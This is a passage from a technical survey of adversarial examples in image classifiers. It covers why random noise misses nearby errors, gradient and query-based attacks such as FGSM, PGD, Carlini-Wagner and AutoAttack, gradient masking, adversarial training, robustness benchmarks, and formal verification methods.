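| A random change from a ball of radius δ makes it get the point wrong | A·(1 − (ε/(1 + δ))²)^(n/2) |

For uniform data (A = 1) with ε = 0.1 and n = 3,072, the classifier gets at most one point in ten million wrong. An adversarial change of length 0.2 works on all but one point in ten million, while a random change of up to that length works less than once in 40,000 tries. By the normal approximation, random changes of length 1 work only about once in 23,000 tries, far below the bound of 2.1%. The adversarial change is easy to find because the gradient of the loss points directly toward the plane. The same change also works on nearly all other points of the class. The score is not steep, since it is one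 coordinate of the input and has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

In this model, a change of length 0.2 usually moves a point out of its own ball and into the other one, where the other label is correct, so switching labels is not a mistake. The model therefore shows why random noise misses a nearby boundary, but not why trained networks have boundaries so close to images whose true classes are much further apart.

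Whether there is a gap between the data and the boundary also matters. In a second model, the classes are two half-balls that face each other across the plane. If they touch, typical points are about 1/√n from the plane, and a random change of length δ typically moves them δ/√n towards or away from it. Both distances shrink at the same rate as n grows, so noise keeps causing errors in any number of dimensions. With a fixed gap, the error rate under noise falls exponentially with n, so a modest gap can be enough for random testing to miss a vulnerability.

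### Measurements on trained networks

To see whether trained networks behave this way, Sutton and colleagues trained a separate network for every pair of classes in CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and a German traffic sign dataset. They also used two networks already trained on ImageNet. They attacked each image by moving it in a straight line along the gradient of the loss until the label changed or the change reached a length of 5. They then tried 2,000 random changes from balls whose radius was a multiple of the attack's length. The table gives results for images not used in training. The first three rows are medians over the problems that pair each class with the next, and the last two columns count only images on which the attack worked.

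| Dataset | Numbers per image | Attack succeeds | Any of 2,000 random changes succeeds, 5 times the length | The same, 10 times the length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 53.0% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| Traffic signs | 2,700 | 77.0% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 90.0% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 94.2% | not measured | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 97.1% | not measured | 1.4% |

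The last two columns make noise look more dangerous than it is, because an image counts if even one of 2,000 random changes succeeds. For example, one aeroplane image counted although only 4 of the 2,000 changes succeeded at ten times the attack's length. Random changes succeed least often on the largest images, as expected from the arithmetic, but the ImageNet networks also differ from the others in design and number of classes.

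Random changes still succeeded far more often than the flat-boundary formula predicts. The formula gives one success in 66 million tries, so 2,000 tries should almost never produce one, but they produced at least one for 40.6% of the attackable CIFAR-10 images. The most likely reason is that an attack along a single gradient line overestimates the distance to the boundary. If the true distance were about 1.7 times shorter, the formula would predict one success in 2,000. Curvature could also contribute.

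Training with uniform noise of up to 0.5 on each pixel value did not help these networks much. Test accuracy fell in all nine CIFAR-10 problems for which Sutton and colleagues report results, and the share of attackable images rose in seven.

### Errors in noise as a sign of nearby errors

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, started from the same geometry and drew what looks like the opposite conclusion. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of an image. If the boundary is a plane at distance d, a share μ = Φ(−d/σ) of the noisy copies falls on the wrong side, so

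d = −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ)

An error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 therefore implies that the nearest error is at distance 0.23 from the original image. In a 3,072-dimensional image, noise of this strength has a typical length of σ√n = 5.54, so the nearest error is about 24 times closer to the original than a typical noisy copy is.

They tested the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that gave a 1% error rate, then used an attack to look for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to what the formula predicts when the error boundary is a plane. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors further away than predicted. Adversarial examples are therefore about as close as we would expect from how often these networks fail in noise.

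For one picture of a panda, the error rate for a single wrong class was a poor guide to the distance of the nearest error overall. An ImageNet network classified 0.1% of the picture's noisy copies as a miniature poodle. From that rate, the formula predicts an image classified as a miniature poodle at distance 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. A search for any wrong class found an error at 0.024, which the network labelled as an indri.

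Ford and colleagues also used the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem that needs no assumption about the shape of the boundary. It implies that if a model gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong, with μ below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies are within a distance of −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. No boundary shape keeps errors farther away than a flat one. The theorem applies to every model, and it doesn't depend on how natural images are distributed, because the only distribution it involves is that of the noise. But it covers only images that already contain noise and doesn't limit how far the clean original can be from an error. Robustness to small changes in clean images can therefore improve without accuracy in noise improving, as it did in an adversarially trained MNIST network compared with an ordinary one.

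The two studies agree on the geometry, and both can be right about the same image. If a CIFAR-10 image is 0.23 from a flat boundary, noise ten times as long as that distance causes an error once in 66 million tries, so Sutton and colleagues would find the image stable. Noise 24 times as long causes an error once in 100 tries, so Ford and colleagues would infer an error nearby. Frequent errors in noise are evidence of close adversarial examples, but finding no errors in a modest sample is not evidence against them.

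Ford and colleagues found that training with noise moderately improved adversarial robustness, while Sutton and colleagues found hardly any improvement. Part of the difference comes from how they measured robustness. Ford and colleagues measured accuracy under small attacks and the distance to the nearest error, while Sutton and colleagues counted every image whose classification could be changed by an attack of length up to 5. By the second measure, an image can become several times harder to attack and still count as attackable. Sutton and colleagues found that attacks became longer as the training noise increased, but they suspect this was because the less accurate networks already misclassified the images that were easiest to attack, so those images were no longer counted.

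### Are adversarial examples inevitable?

Some researchers have gone further and argued that no classifier can avoid adversarial examples in high dimensions. The argument relies on concentration of measure: in many high-dimensional distributions, enlarging any set of non-negligible probability by a small distance makes it cover almost everything. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) states the resulting limit on robust accuracy for any distribution. If a model has an error rate of at least α, its errors form a set with probability at least α. Its robust accuracy against changes of size up to ε therefore cannot exceed 1 minus the smallest probability that any such set can have after being enlarged by ε.

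Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, compared random testing with a worst-case search on a task with known answers. The data lie on two concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions, and the network must decide which sphere a point is on. After training on 50 million points, a network made no errors on 20 million random test points. A search restricted to the sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

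"Adversarial Spheres" proves that, for a classifier separating two concentric spheres in n dimensions, the average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error is at most of order Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where p is the accuracy on that sphere. If the constant is 1, as in the paper's plotted curve, an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions limits the average distance to about 0.10. Doubling that limit would require an error rate of about one in 600,000. Trained networks with three different architectures came close to the limit.

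The first premise of this argument is that the model makes some errors, and the limit does not apply if it makes none. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network that made none. It squared its hidden units instead of using max(0, z), so its decision boundary was an ellipsoid. With unlimited training data, all 500 axes of the ellipsoid fell between the two spheres. With a million training points, more than half of the axes fell outside that range, although the estimated error rate was still 10⁻¹¹ or lower.

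Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, dropped this premise. According to *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), their result is that adversarial examples are inevitable even for perfect classifiers if the inputs are spread over the unit hypercube and no class's density is too high anywhere. The argument no longer needs classification errors because the classes themselves are large sets. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) explains that any division of a sphere, ball or cube into a few parts of non-negligible size leaves most points close to a different part.

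Even a perfect classifier can have adversarial examples, in the sense that a small change to the input changes its answer. Suppose the inputs are images of 3,072 independent, uniformly random pixel values, and the task is to decide whether the average brightness is above one half. A typical image is only 0.29 from the boundary in L2 distance, while two random images are about 22.6 apart. Shifting every pixel value by about 1.3 of the 255 grey steps is typically enough to change the answer. The average brightness is then on the other side of one half, so the new answer is also correct. A theorem about perfect classifiers therefore shows that the classes lie close together, and it implies a mistake only if we also assume that such a small change leaves the correct answer the same.

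### Natural images and human vision

The density premise is much stronger than it sounds. In the two-ball model, A multiplies an exponentially small number, but with the values used above (ε = 0.1, δ = 0.2 and n = 3,072) all three bounds become useless once A exceeds about 10 million. A class of images that varied over the full range in 10 directions of the cube, and over half the range in the other 3,062, would have 2^3062 times the uniform density, or roughly 10^922. Natural images are far more concentrated than this. Salvatore and colleagues estimated that the images of one class vary in only about 10 dimensions, and Bubeck and Sellke cited an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet.

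If the data vary in so few dimensions, concentration along the data is too weak to guarantee that imperceptible changes will lead to errors. On a sphere of radius 1, with an error rate of 1%, the average distance to the nearest error can be at most about 0.04 in 3,072 dimensions, but about 0.37 in 40. In Gilmer and colleagues' experiments, a search found no errors below 100 dimensions, though this does not prove that there were none.

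Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) point out in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* that many directions lead away from low-dimensional data in a high-dimensional space, and that a network can classify the data correctly while misclassifying points just beside them. These errors result from what the network learned and may be avoidable.

Human vision also tests the premises, because the theorems apply to any classifier, including a person sorting pictures. If natural images met the premises, tiny changes would alter most people's answers about most images. The changes that fool networks do not have this effect. People also classified images with Gaussian noise better than networks did in a 2017 comparison by Dodge and Karam, which Ford and colleagues cite. This is good evidence against the premises, but it is not conclusive, because the changes that fool networks were designed for networks.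 Researchers cannot calculate a gradient through a person's visual system to find the changes that would work best on people.

L2 distance also doesn't track what people notice. A change of length 1 in a 32 by 32 colour image can shift every pixel value by less than 5 grey steps, or shift a single value from 0 to full brightness. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, concludes for similar reasons that the sphere bound probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself. High dimension explains why random tests miss nearby errors, but it doesn't show that every accurate image classifier must have them.

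### What sampling can establish about a deployed model

If N independent noisy inputs produce no error, the true error rate under that noise is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. For 2,000 noisy copies of one image, the limit is 0.15%. If σ = 0.1 and the boundary is flat, the nearest error would then be at least 0.30 away. Showing that it is at least 1 away at the same noise level would take about 4 × 10²³ copies.

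Stronger noise reduces the number dramatically, to about 130 copies at σ = 0.5, but then the model has to cope with the noise. Ford and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with noise of only σ = 0.15, and it classified just 77.5% of test images correctly in the same noise. The inference also requires a flat boundary, which the samples do not verify. (Randomized smoothing avoids this assumption by certifying a different classifier, one that takes a vote over noisy copies.)

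Sampling is the right test when the disturbances in use are random and resemble those in the test, as with noise from a camera sensor. A failure rate of one in 66 million would then mean one failure about every 26 days at thirty images a second. That may be acceptable for some uses, but a low failure rate under random noise offers no protection against an attacker who can calculate a gradient and cause the failure at will.

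When a defence is tested on random noise, a bad result is more informative than a good one. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that had only made the gradient useless to attackers, and none improved accuracy in noise. A simple noise test would have raised doubts about these defences before anyone devised a better attack.

Good results may not carry over even to nearly identical noise. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network with Gaussian noise, and it was 57% accurate on images with severe noise. Its accuracy was only 10% on the same kind of noisy images saved as JPEG files, although people can hardly see the difference.

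## Searching for counterexamples among continuous inputs

Random noise rarely finds the errors closest to an image, so an attacker needs a better way to choose directions. For continuous inputs such as pixel values, the gradient provides one. (Words can't move by small steps, so in text a gradient can only suggest which token to swap.) One way to set up the search is to fix the perturbation set and look for the change that raises the loss most:

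maximise loss(x + r, y) subject to ‖r‖∞ ≤ ε

where y is the correct class. The alternative, which Szegedy and colleagues chose, is to insist on a wrong answer and look for the shortest change that produces it. In both cases the search may miss an error, and only a proof, for instance from an exact solver, can rule one out.

### One step or many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), proposed by Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step and treats the loss as if it were linear near x. If g is the gradient of the loss at x, a change r raises a linear loss by g·r. The L-infinity ball lets every pixel move by up to ε regardless of the others, so the best r moves each pixel by the full ε in the direction of its own gradient:

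r = ε·sign(g)

The loss then rises by ε times the sum of the absolute values of g. In an L2 ball, the best change is ε·g/‖g‖, which moves the most sensitive pixels furthest.

For logistic regression, which turns one linear score into a probability, the FGSM step is exactly the worst change in the ball. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised that rate to 99%. Changing each pixel by 0.25 is a large change, but people can still read the digits because nearly every MNIST pixel is either blank or full ink. For a deeper network, the step only approximates the worst change, yet one such network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked test images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

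In a deep network the gradient changes along the way, so a single long step can end up somewhere unhelpful. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues made the standard attack in 2017, takes many short steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

r ← clip(r + α·sign(∇loss(x + r, y)), −ε, ε)

The attack starts from a random r in the ball and moves every pixel by α. It then projects the result back into the ball, which here just means resetting any pixel change larger than ε to ε. The attacker usually repeats the whole run from several random starts and counts the image as an error if any run succeeds. (The name says "descent" because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative.)

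The strength of a PGD attack depends on its step size and number of steps. With ε = 8/255, a common choice is ten steps of 2/255, which is enough to move a pixel from one edge of the ball to the other. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) found that PGD did less damage than FGSM to a small network that detects phishing links. Averaged over radii from 0 to 0.3, the network's accuracy was 72.5% under PGD and 61.0% under FGSM. But their PGD took ten steps of 0.01, so it could move an input by only about 0.1, and further tests confirmed that the step size had caused the anomaly.

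### The shortest successful change

The attack that Carlini and Wagner published in 2016 returns to the question of how short a successful change can be. Let m(x′) be the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, so that m is negative once the answer is wrong. In its simplest form, the attack minimises

‖r‖₂² + c·max(m(x + r), −κ)

The first term keeps the change short. The second lowers m only until it reaches −κ. With κ = 0 any wrong answer is enough, while a larger κ requires a more confident one. To keep the pixels between 0 and 1, the attack writes each pixel of the altered image as (1 + tanh w)/2 and optimises w, which can take any value. The attacker tries several values of c and keeps the shortest change that works.

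Szegedy's team had made a similar trade-off but used the ordinary loss in place of m. The gradient of that loss shrinks as the network becomes more confident. With two classes, its length is the length of m's gradient times the probability of the wrong class, which is about two billionths when the scores are 20 apart. Defensive distillation, an early defence, produced networks with such extreme scores that attacks on the loss had almost no gradient to follow. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of robustness testing, traces the arms race between attacks and defences to Carlini and Wagner's success against defensive distillation.

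### Searches without a gradient

An attacker who can only query a model has no gradient to calculate. If the model returns scores, the attacker can estimate one. ZOO, the simplest such method, changes one input at a time by a small δ and measures the effect:

g_j ≈ (loss(x + δ·e_j, y) − loss(x, y))/δ

where e_j is 1 for input j and 0 elsewhere. A full estimate for a 32 by 32 colour image takes 3,073 queries. Square Attack doesn't estimate a gradient at all. It changes a randomly placed square of pixels, keeps the change if the loss rises, and tries again.

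HopSkipJump needs only the model's predicted labels. It starts from a misclassified input and runs a binary search between that input and the original to find a point on the decision boundary. It then applies many small random changes to this point and checks which side of the boundary each result falls on. It reverses the changes that land on the original's side and averages them all to estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary. The attack takes a step in that direction, runs another binary search to get closer to the original, and repeats the process.

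An attacker can also train a copy of the model and attack the copy, as Biggio and colleagues did with PDF detectors.

### AutoAttack

A badly tuned attack makes a defence look better than it is, so Croce and Hein (2020) combined four attacks into AutoAttack, a package that needs no tuning. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that shorten their steps when progress stalls. One of these uses the ordinary loss. The other uses the margin divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, a ratio that doesn't change when all the scores are multiplied by a constant. The third attack, FAB, looks for the nearest point on the decision boundary, and the fourth is Square Attack. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

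Talluri reports that Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended models and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had claimed in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points. AutoAttack is now the usual test. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, a defence paper from 2026, reports accuracy under AutoAttack, FGSM, PGD and a Carlini-Wagner attack. But Talluri also cites an attack that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

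### An error behind a flat region

Consider a tiny network with two inputs and the score

s = 1 − 2·max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.2)

Suppose a network computes the score s = 1 − 2 max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.2) and changes its answer when s is negative. The original input is (0, 0), and each coordinate may change by up to 0.4. At (0, 0), x₁ + x₂ − 0.2 is −0.2, so the max is 0 and s is 1. Small changes leave the max at 0, so the gradient is zero. FGSM therefore leaves the input unchanged, and so does PGD if it starts at the original input. ZOO also measures no effect on s from small changes. Yet at (0.4, 0.4), s is 1 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.2, so the network's answer is wrong.

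A random restart can find it, for example by starting at (0.2, 0.1). The score s there is 0.8 and its gradient is (−2, −2), so increasing both coordinates lowers the score. With steps of 0.1, PGD moves to (0.3, 0.2), where s = 0.4, and then to (0.4, 0.3), where s = 0. The next step would reach (0.5, 0.4), but the projection moves it back to (0.4, 0.4), where the answer changes.

About 28% of random starting points in this square have a usable gradient, so ten restarts succeed 96% of the time. Only one random point in 128 is itself an error.

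Restarts are much less reliable in high dimensions. With 3,072 inputs, the same function is s = 1 − 4·max(0, a − 0.1), where a is the average of the inputs (with two inputs, this is the original formula). Setting every input to 0.4 still produces an error. But at a random starting point, a is close to 0, with a standard deviation of 0.004. The slope begins at a = 0.1, which is 24 standard deviations away, so no realistic number of restarts will find it.

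This is gradient masking, where errors exist within the perturbation set but the gradient doesn't lead to them. An attacker who knows the network can get around it here by calculating the score as usual but replacing max(0, z) with z when calculating the gradient. The gradient at the original input then points towards the error, and a single FGSM step with ε = 0.4 reaches it, even with 3,072 inputs. Researchers call this kind of substitution backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

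Rajhans and Khawarev saw masking in practice with XGBoost, a classifier built from decision trees, whose score is constant within small regions. It averaged 98% accuracy on phishing links under ZOO, almost the same as with no attack, but only 36% under Square Attack. Raising ZOO's number of steps from 20 to 200 made no difference. They attacked only 300 test examples in a single run, but the 62-point gap is far too large to be due to chance.

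### Defences that adapted searches overturned

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in 2018 that masking was common among published defences. By Talluri's count, they broke seven defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They used BPDA when a defence contained a step without a useful gradient. If a defence changed the image at random before classifying it, they averaged the gradient over many random draws so that the attack would work against a typical one.

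Researchers responded by attacking their own defences with searches adapted to them, but often not well enough. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues circumvented thirteen more defences from leading conferences, whose developers had already tried such searches.

One of these defences kept only the k largest activations in each layer and set the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which activations are kept, so the score has many small jumps and the gradient at any single point is of little use. Tramèr's team instead estimated the slope from many random points nearby. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended networks, one network of this kind has an accuracy of 18.50% under AutoAttack and 7.40% under a longer search. The accuracy cited there for a related network under the adapted attack is 0.16%.

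Gradient masking has also affected more recent methods. Some defences clean up an image with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, before classifying it. Talluri reports that the robustness of these defences collapses when the attacker calculates the gradient correctly and samples enough of the defence's random choices. Even TRADES masks gradients under some settings.

Some researchers hope to learn more from the path PGD takes than from the final accuracy. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded 20-step paths for 3,000 Fashion-MNIST images per network. The networks were small and were trained either normally or adversarially with a radius of 0.1 or 0.2. Adversarially trained networks with substantially different robust accuracies showed similar average rises in loss and similar agreement between successive gradients. The step at which the answer first changed separated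 them better, probably because it depends on how far the attack has to go. A smooth path is therefore weak evidence of robustness, at least for networks like these.

### Adversarial training

The same searches can be used to make networks more robust. Adversarial training looks for weights θ that minimise the average worst-case loss over the training data:

minimise over θ: average of [ max loss(x + r, y) over ‖r‖∞ ≤ ε ]

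For each batch of images, the training program attacks the network by altering the images, then adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss on the altered images. It has to repeat the attack for every batch because alterations that fooled the network before a weight update may not fool it afterward.

Goodfellow and colleagues used an early version of adversarial training that gave equal weight to the loss on ordinary images and the loss on FGSM images. This reduced an MNIST network's error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same maximum size left the error rate at 86% to 90%. When the adversarially trained network made mistakes, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

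The 17.9% figure measures resistance to FGSM only. Training against a one-step attack can produce a network whose gradient no longer leads that attack to the errors, even though the errors remain. Multi-step PGD is less prone to this failure, but training with it takes a lot of computation. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, report that training with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as ordinary training.

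Researchers therefore keep trying to make attacks work with little compute. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that collapsed in half its runs. A safeguard prevented the collapse in all four runs on CIFAR-10, and accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45%. A multi-step method did better but used several times as much compute.

Multi-step training has its own problem, robust overfitting. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows it in a network trained with ten-step PGD, whose accuracy on attacked test images jumped when the learning rate first dropped, at epoch 100, and then fell as training continued. Stopping early helps. More training data also helps, which is why the most robust networks learn largely from synthetic images.

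### Where robust accuracy stands

The usual benchmark is CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity ball of radius 8/255. On RobustBench, Madry and colleagues' 2018 network has a robust accuracy of 44.04%. The leading network, by Bartoldson and colleagues, has a robust accuracy of 73.71% and classifies 93.68% of unaltered images correctly. It was still first in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, June 2026) also lists it as first.

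Bartoldson and colleagues trained this network on 500 million samples, mostly synthetic, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. To choose its size, they first fitted a scaling law to many smaller training runs:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. E is the loss that would remain no matter how large N and D became. B and E depend on the quality of the synthetic images. The runs used networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters, and 5 million to 100 million images.

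The fit suggested that earlier record holders were too large for the amount of data they had used. A network with 79 million parameters beat the previous record holder, which had 267 million, by about one point when trained with the same amount of computation.

The law also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect synthetic images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. This prediction extrapolates across about nine powers of ten, from one family of networks and one training recipe. It is strong evidence that scaling up current methods is impractical, but much weaker evidence that no method can exceed 90%.

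To examine the remaining errors, three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 altered images that the best network had misclassified. The people got about 64% of them right on average, and GPT-4 got 44%. If the people had also classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their overall accuracy would have been 90.46%.

The team judged that 727 of the images no longer clearly showed their original class. For 39% of these, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. Without the 727 images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.49%.

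The match between 90.46% and the predicted plateau is suggestive but may be a coincidence. The attack was aimed at the network, so people's accuracy could be lower under an attack designed for them. Three raters from the same team are also a small and unrepresentative sample.

### Higher scores that did not last

Several teams have reported that adding a component to an existing robust network raised its score. MeanSparse, for example, removes small variations in a network's internal features. The table uses figures from RobustBench, including its leaderboard for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

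| Added component | Original network | With the component, AutoAttack | With the component, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable neural ODE, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse on a 2023 network, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse on Bartoldson's network, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

All four gains disappeared under further attacks, and each network ended up slightly below its original score. The attacks on MeanSparse used BPDA. For the neural ODE, adding adversarial images made against the original network was enough.

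Wang reports a new gain of the same kind from replacing the final layer of Bartoldson's network with one based on distances, which raised robust accuracy from 74.1% to 76.4%. Because the new layer obscures the gradient, Wang attacked it through smoother stand-ins. But the tests covered only a quarter of the test images and used 40 attack steps instead of the usual 100. Given the record of such components, it would be premature to count this as progress before other researchers have attacked it.

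### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Robust networks make more mistakes on unaltered images than ordinary ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 186 robust networks on RobustBench with ordinary networks. The last two columns give the average difference in accuracy on unaltered images, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Robust networks | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy | Against the best ordinary network | Against a similar architecture |
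|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −12.01 | −7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −7.71 | −3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −29.47 | −17.47 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −17.88 | −8.52 |

The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks in the first row do better than the average, but are still 5.85 points behind the best ordinary network, which scores 99.5%. That gap exaggerates the accuracy lost to robustness, because the best ordinary network also has a better architecture. Comparing similar architectures understates the loss for the leading networks, because they trained on millions of synthetic images that their ordinary counterparts never saw. About half of the comparisons between similar architectures also rely on a related architecture because Bunzel had no figure for the exact one.

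### Larger models and vision-language models

Much larger models are more robust to visible changes. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image models. These included CLIP and SigLIP, which learn from images paired with text, and part of PaliGemma, a model that answers questions about images. The researchers covered images with translucent patterns, added noise and changed the artistic style, with no limit on the size of the change.

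On average, ten times as much training data lowered the share of successful attacks by about 3 percentage points, and a model ten times as large lowered it by about 13. The best model, DINOv2-G, still failed on 10.3%. Six people who classified images with one of the patterns applied were more than 93% accurate at every pattern strength, though they had only ten classes to choose from.

These attacks didn't use the models' gradients, so the results provide little evidence about small worst-case changes. Talluri cites a study which found that adversarial changes disrupted the ability of AI agents that work with images and text to locate things in images and use tools. This suggests that the problem persists in vision-language models, but it doesn't provide a robust accuracy to compare with the CIFAR-10 figures.

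## Proving that no counterexample exists

A network can contain errors that even a very long search fails to find. Zhou, Shen and colleagues showed this in *SoundnessBench* (2024) by training 26 small networks, with 10 to 75 inputs each, to give a wrong answer at 260 chosen points and to resist attacks everywhere else. They then attacked the networks with AutoAttack and with PGD, using 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each. For 206 of the 260 points, the attacks found no error in the surrounding ball, although each ball contained at least one.

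These errors occupy unusually small regions. In the two networks that Zhou and colleagues examined, the hidden errors were on average less than 0.001 from a correctly classified input, in balls of radius 0.2 and 0.5. Errors in ordinary networks may be easier to find, but ruling errors out still requires an argument that covers every point in the ball at once.

### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is a program that takes a network, an input and a perturbation set, and tries to determine whether the set contains a counterexample. It returns "robust", "not robust" or "unknown". A verifier is sound if it returns "robust" only when no counterexample exists. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns either "robust" or "not robust".

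A program that always answered "unknown" would be sound but useless. The Lipschitz radius gives a sound but incomplete method that proves some inputs robust and leaves the rest undecided. The French verifier PyRAT is both sound and complete for ReLU networks, according to its developers' entry in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

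### Interval bound propagation

The simplest verifiers calculate a range for every number in the network, starting from the ranges of the inputs. This is interval bound propagation. The two-input network from the section on continuous search computes

s = 1 − 2·max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.2)

and its answer is wrong when s is negative. If the original input is (0, 0) and ε is 0.3, the ranges are:

- x₁ and x₂: from −0.3 to 0.3
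- x₁ + x₂ − 0.2: from −0.8 to 0.4
- max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.2): from 0 to 0.4
- s: from 0.2 to 1

The score never falls below 0.2, so the input is certified at this radius. The calculation uses no gradients, so the flat region that stopped PGD doesn't affect it.

For any ε of at least 0.1, the lower bound on s is 1.4 − 4ε. It reaches zero at ε = 0.35 and −0.2 at ε = 0.4. The bound is exact in this network because it equals the score of the known error at (0.4, 0.4), but in most networks a negative lower bound does not show whether an error exists.

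The bounds become loose when the same quantity affects the output through more than one path. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), where ReLU(x) is max(0, x) and x lies between −1 and 1, is always 0. Interval bound propagation gives each term a range from 0 to 1 but does not track that the terms are equal, so it gives the difference a range from −1 to 1.

Larger networks contain many near-copies of this expression. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026), one family of test networks uses differences ReLU(x + b) − ReLU(x + c), with b greater than c. Each difference is at least 0 for every x, but with b = 0.1, c = 0 and x between −1 and 1, its interval lower bound is −1. The score of the correct class is a positive constant plus the average of many such differences. If the constant is 0.5, the interval lower bound on the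 score is −0.5, although the score never falls below 0.5.

Interval bounds can be extremely loose in trained networks too. On 16 of the problems that Troxell and colleagues took from an existing MNIST benchmark, the interval bound was lower than the smallest margin they found by sampling, and the gap was at least 200,000 times the size of that margin.

Better verifiers keep track of how each quantity depends on the inputs. They enclose each ReLU between two straight lines and carry the lines' formulas through the network. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and at least αx, for any α from 0 to 1. With α = ½, the lower bound on ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is

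x/2 − (x + 1)/2 = −½

This is twice as good as the interval bound, but still not 0. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the competition in 2025 and 2026, uses gradient ascent to choose the values of α that give the tightest bounds.

### Exact methods and their cost

The remaining looseness comes from the bend in each ReLU. If the ranges show that a unit's input is never positive within the ball, its output is always 0. If its input is never negative, the unit passes it on unchanged. In both cases the unit is linear throughout the ball, so its bounds can be exact. Only undecided units, whose input range includes both signs, add looseness.

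In branch and bound, the verifier picks one undecided unit, splits the problem into a case where the unit's input is negative and a case where it is positive, and calculates new bounds for each. In the example above, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) becomes 0 − 0 in one case and x − x in the other, and the linear formulas give exactly 0 in both. A case is proved once its lower bound on the margin is positive. The verifier keeps splitting the others until it has proved every case or found a counterexample. For networks with few inputs, it can split the input ranges instead.

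Mixed-integer programming expresses the same two cases as constraints. Suppose an undecided unit has output y and an input z between l and u. The constraints are

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

where a must be 0 or 1. Setting a = 0 forces y to be 0, and setting a = 1 forces y to equal z. A general-purpose solver can then find the lowest margin in the ball, or the smallest radius at which an error becomes possible. In the two-input network, s can only fall to zero if a = 1 and x₁ + x₂ reaches 0.7. The smallest radius that allows this is 0.35, the same as before.

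Satisfiability solvers search the ball for an input that makes the network score a wrong class at least as high as the correct one. Such an input is a counterexample, and if the solver proves that none exists, the network is robust in the ball. NeuralSAT, a verifier of this type, tries combinations of cases for the undecided units. When a combination proves impossible, the verifier records the conflict and skips other combinations that contain it.

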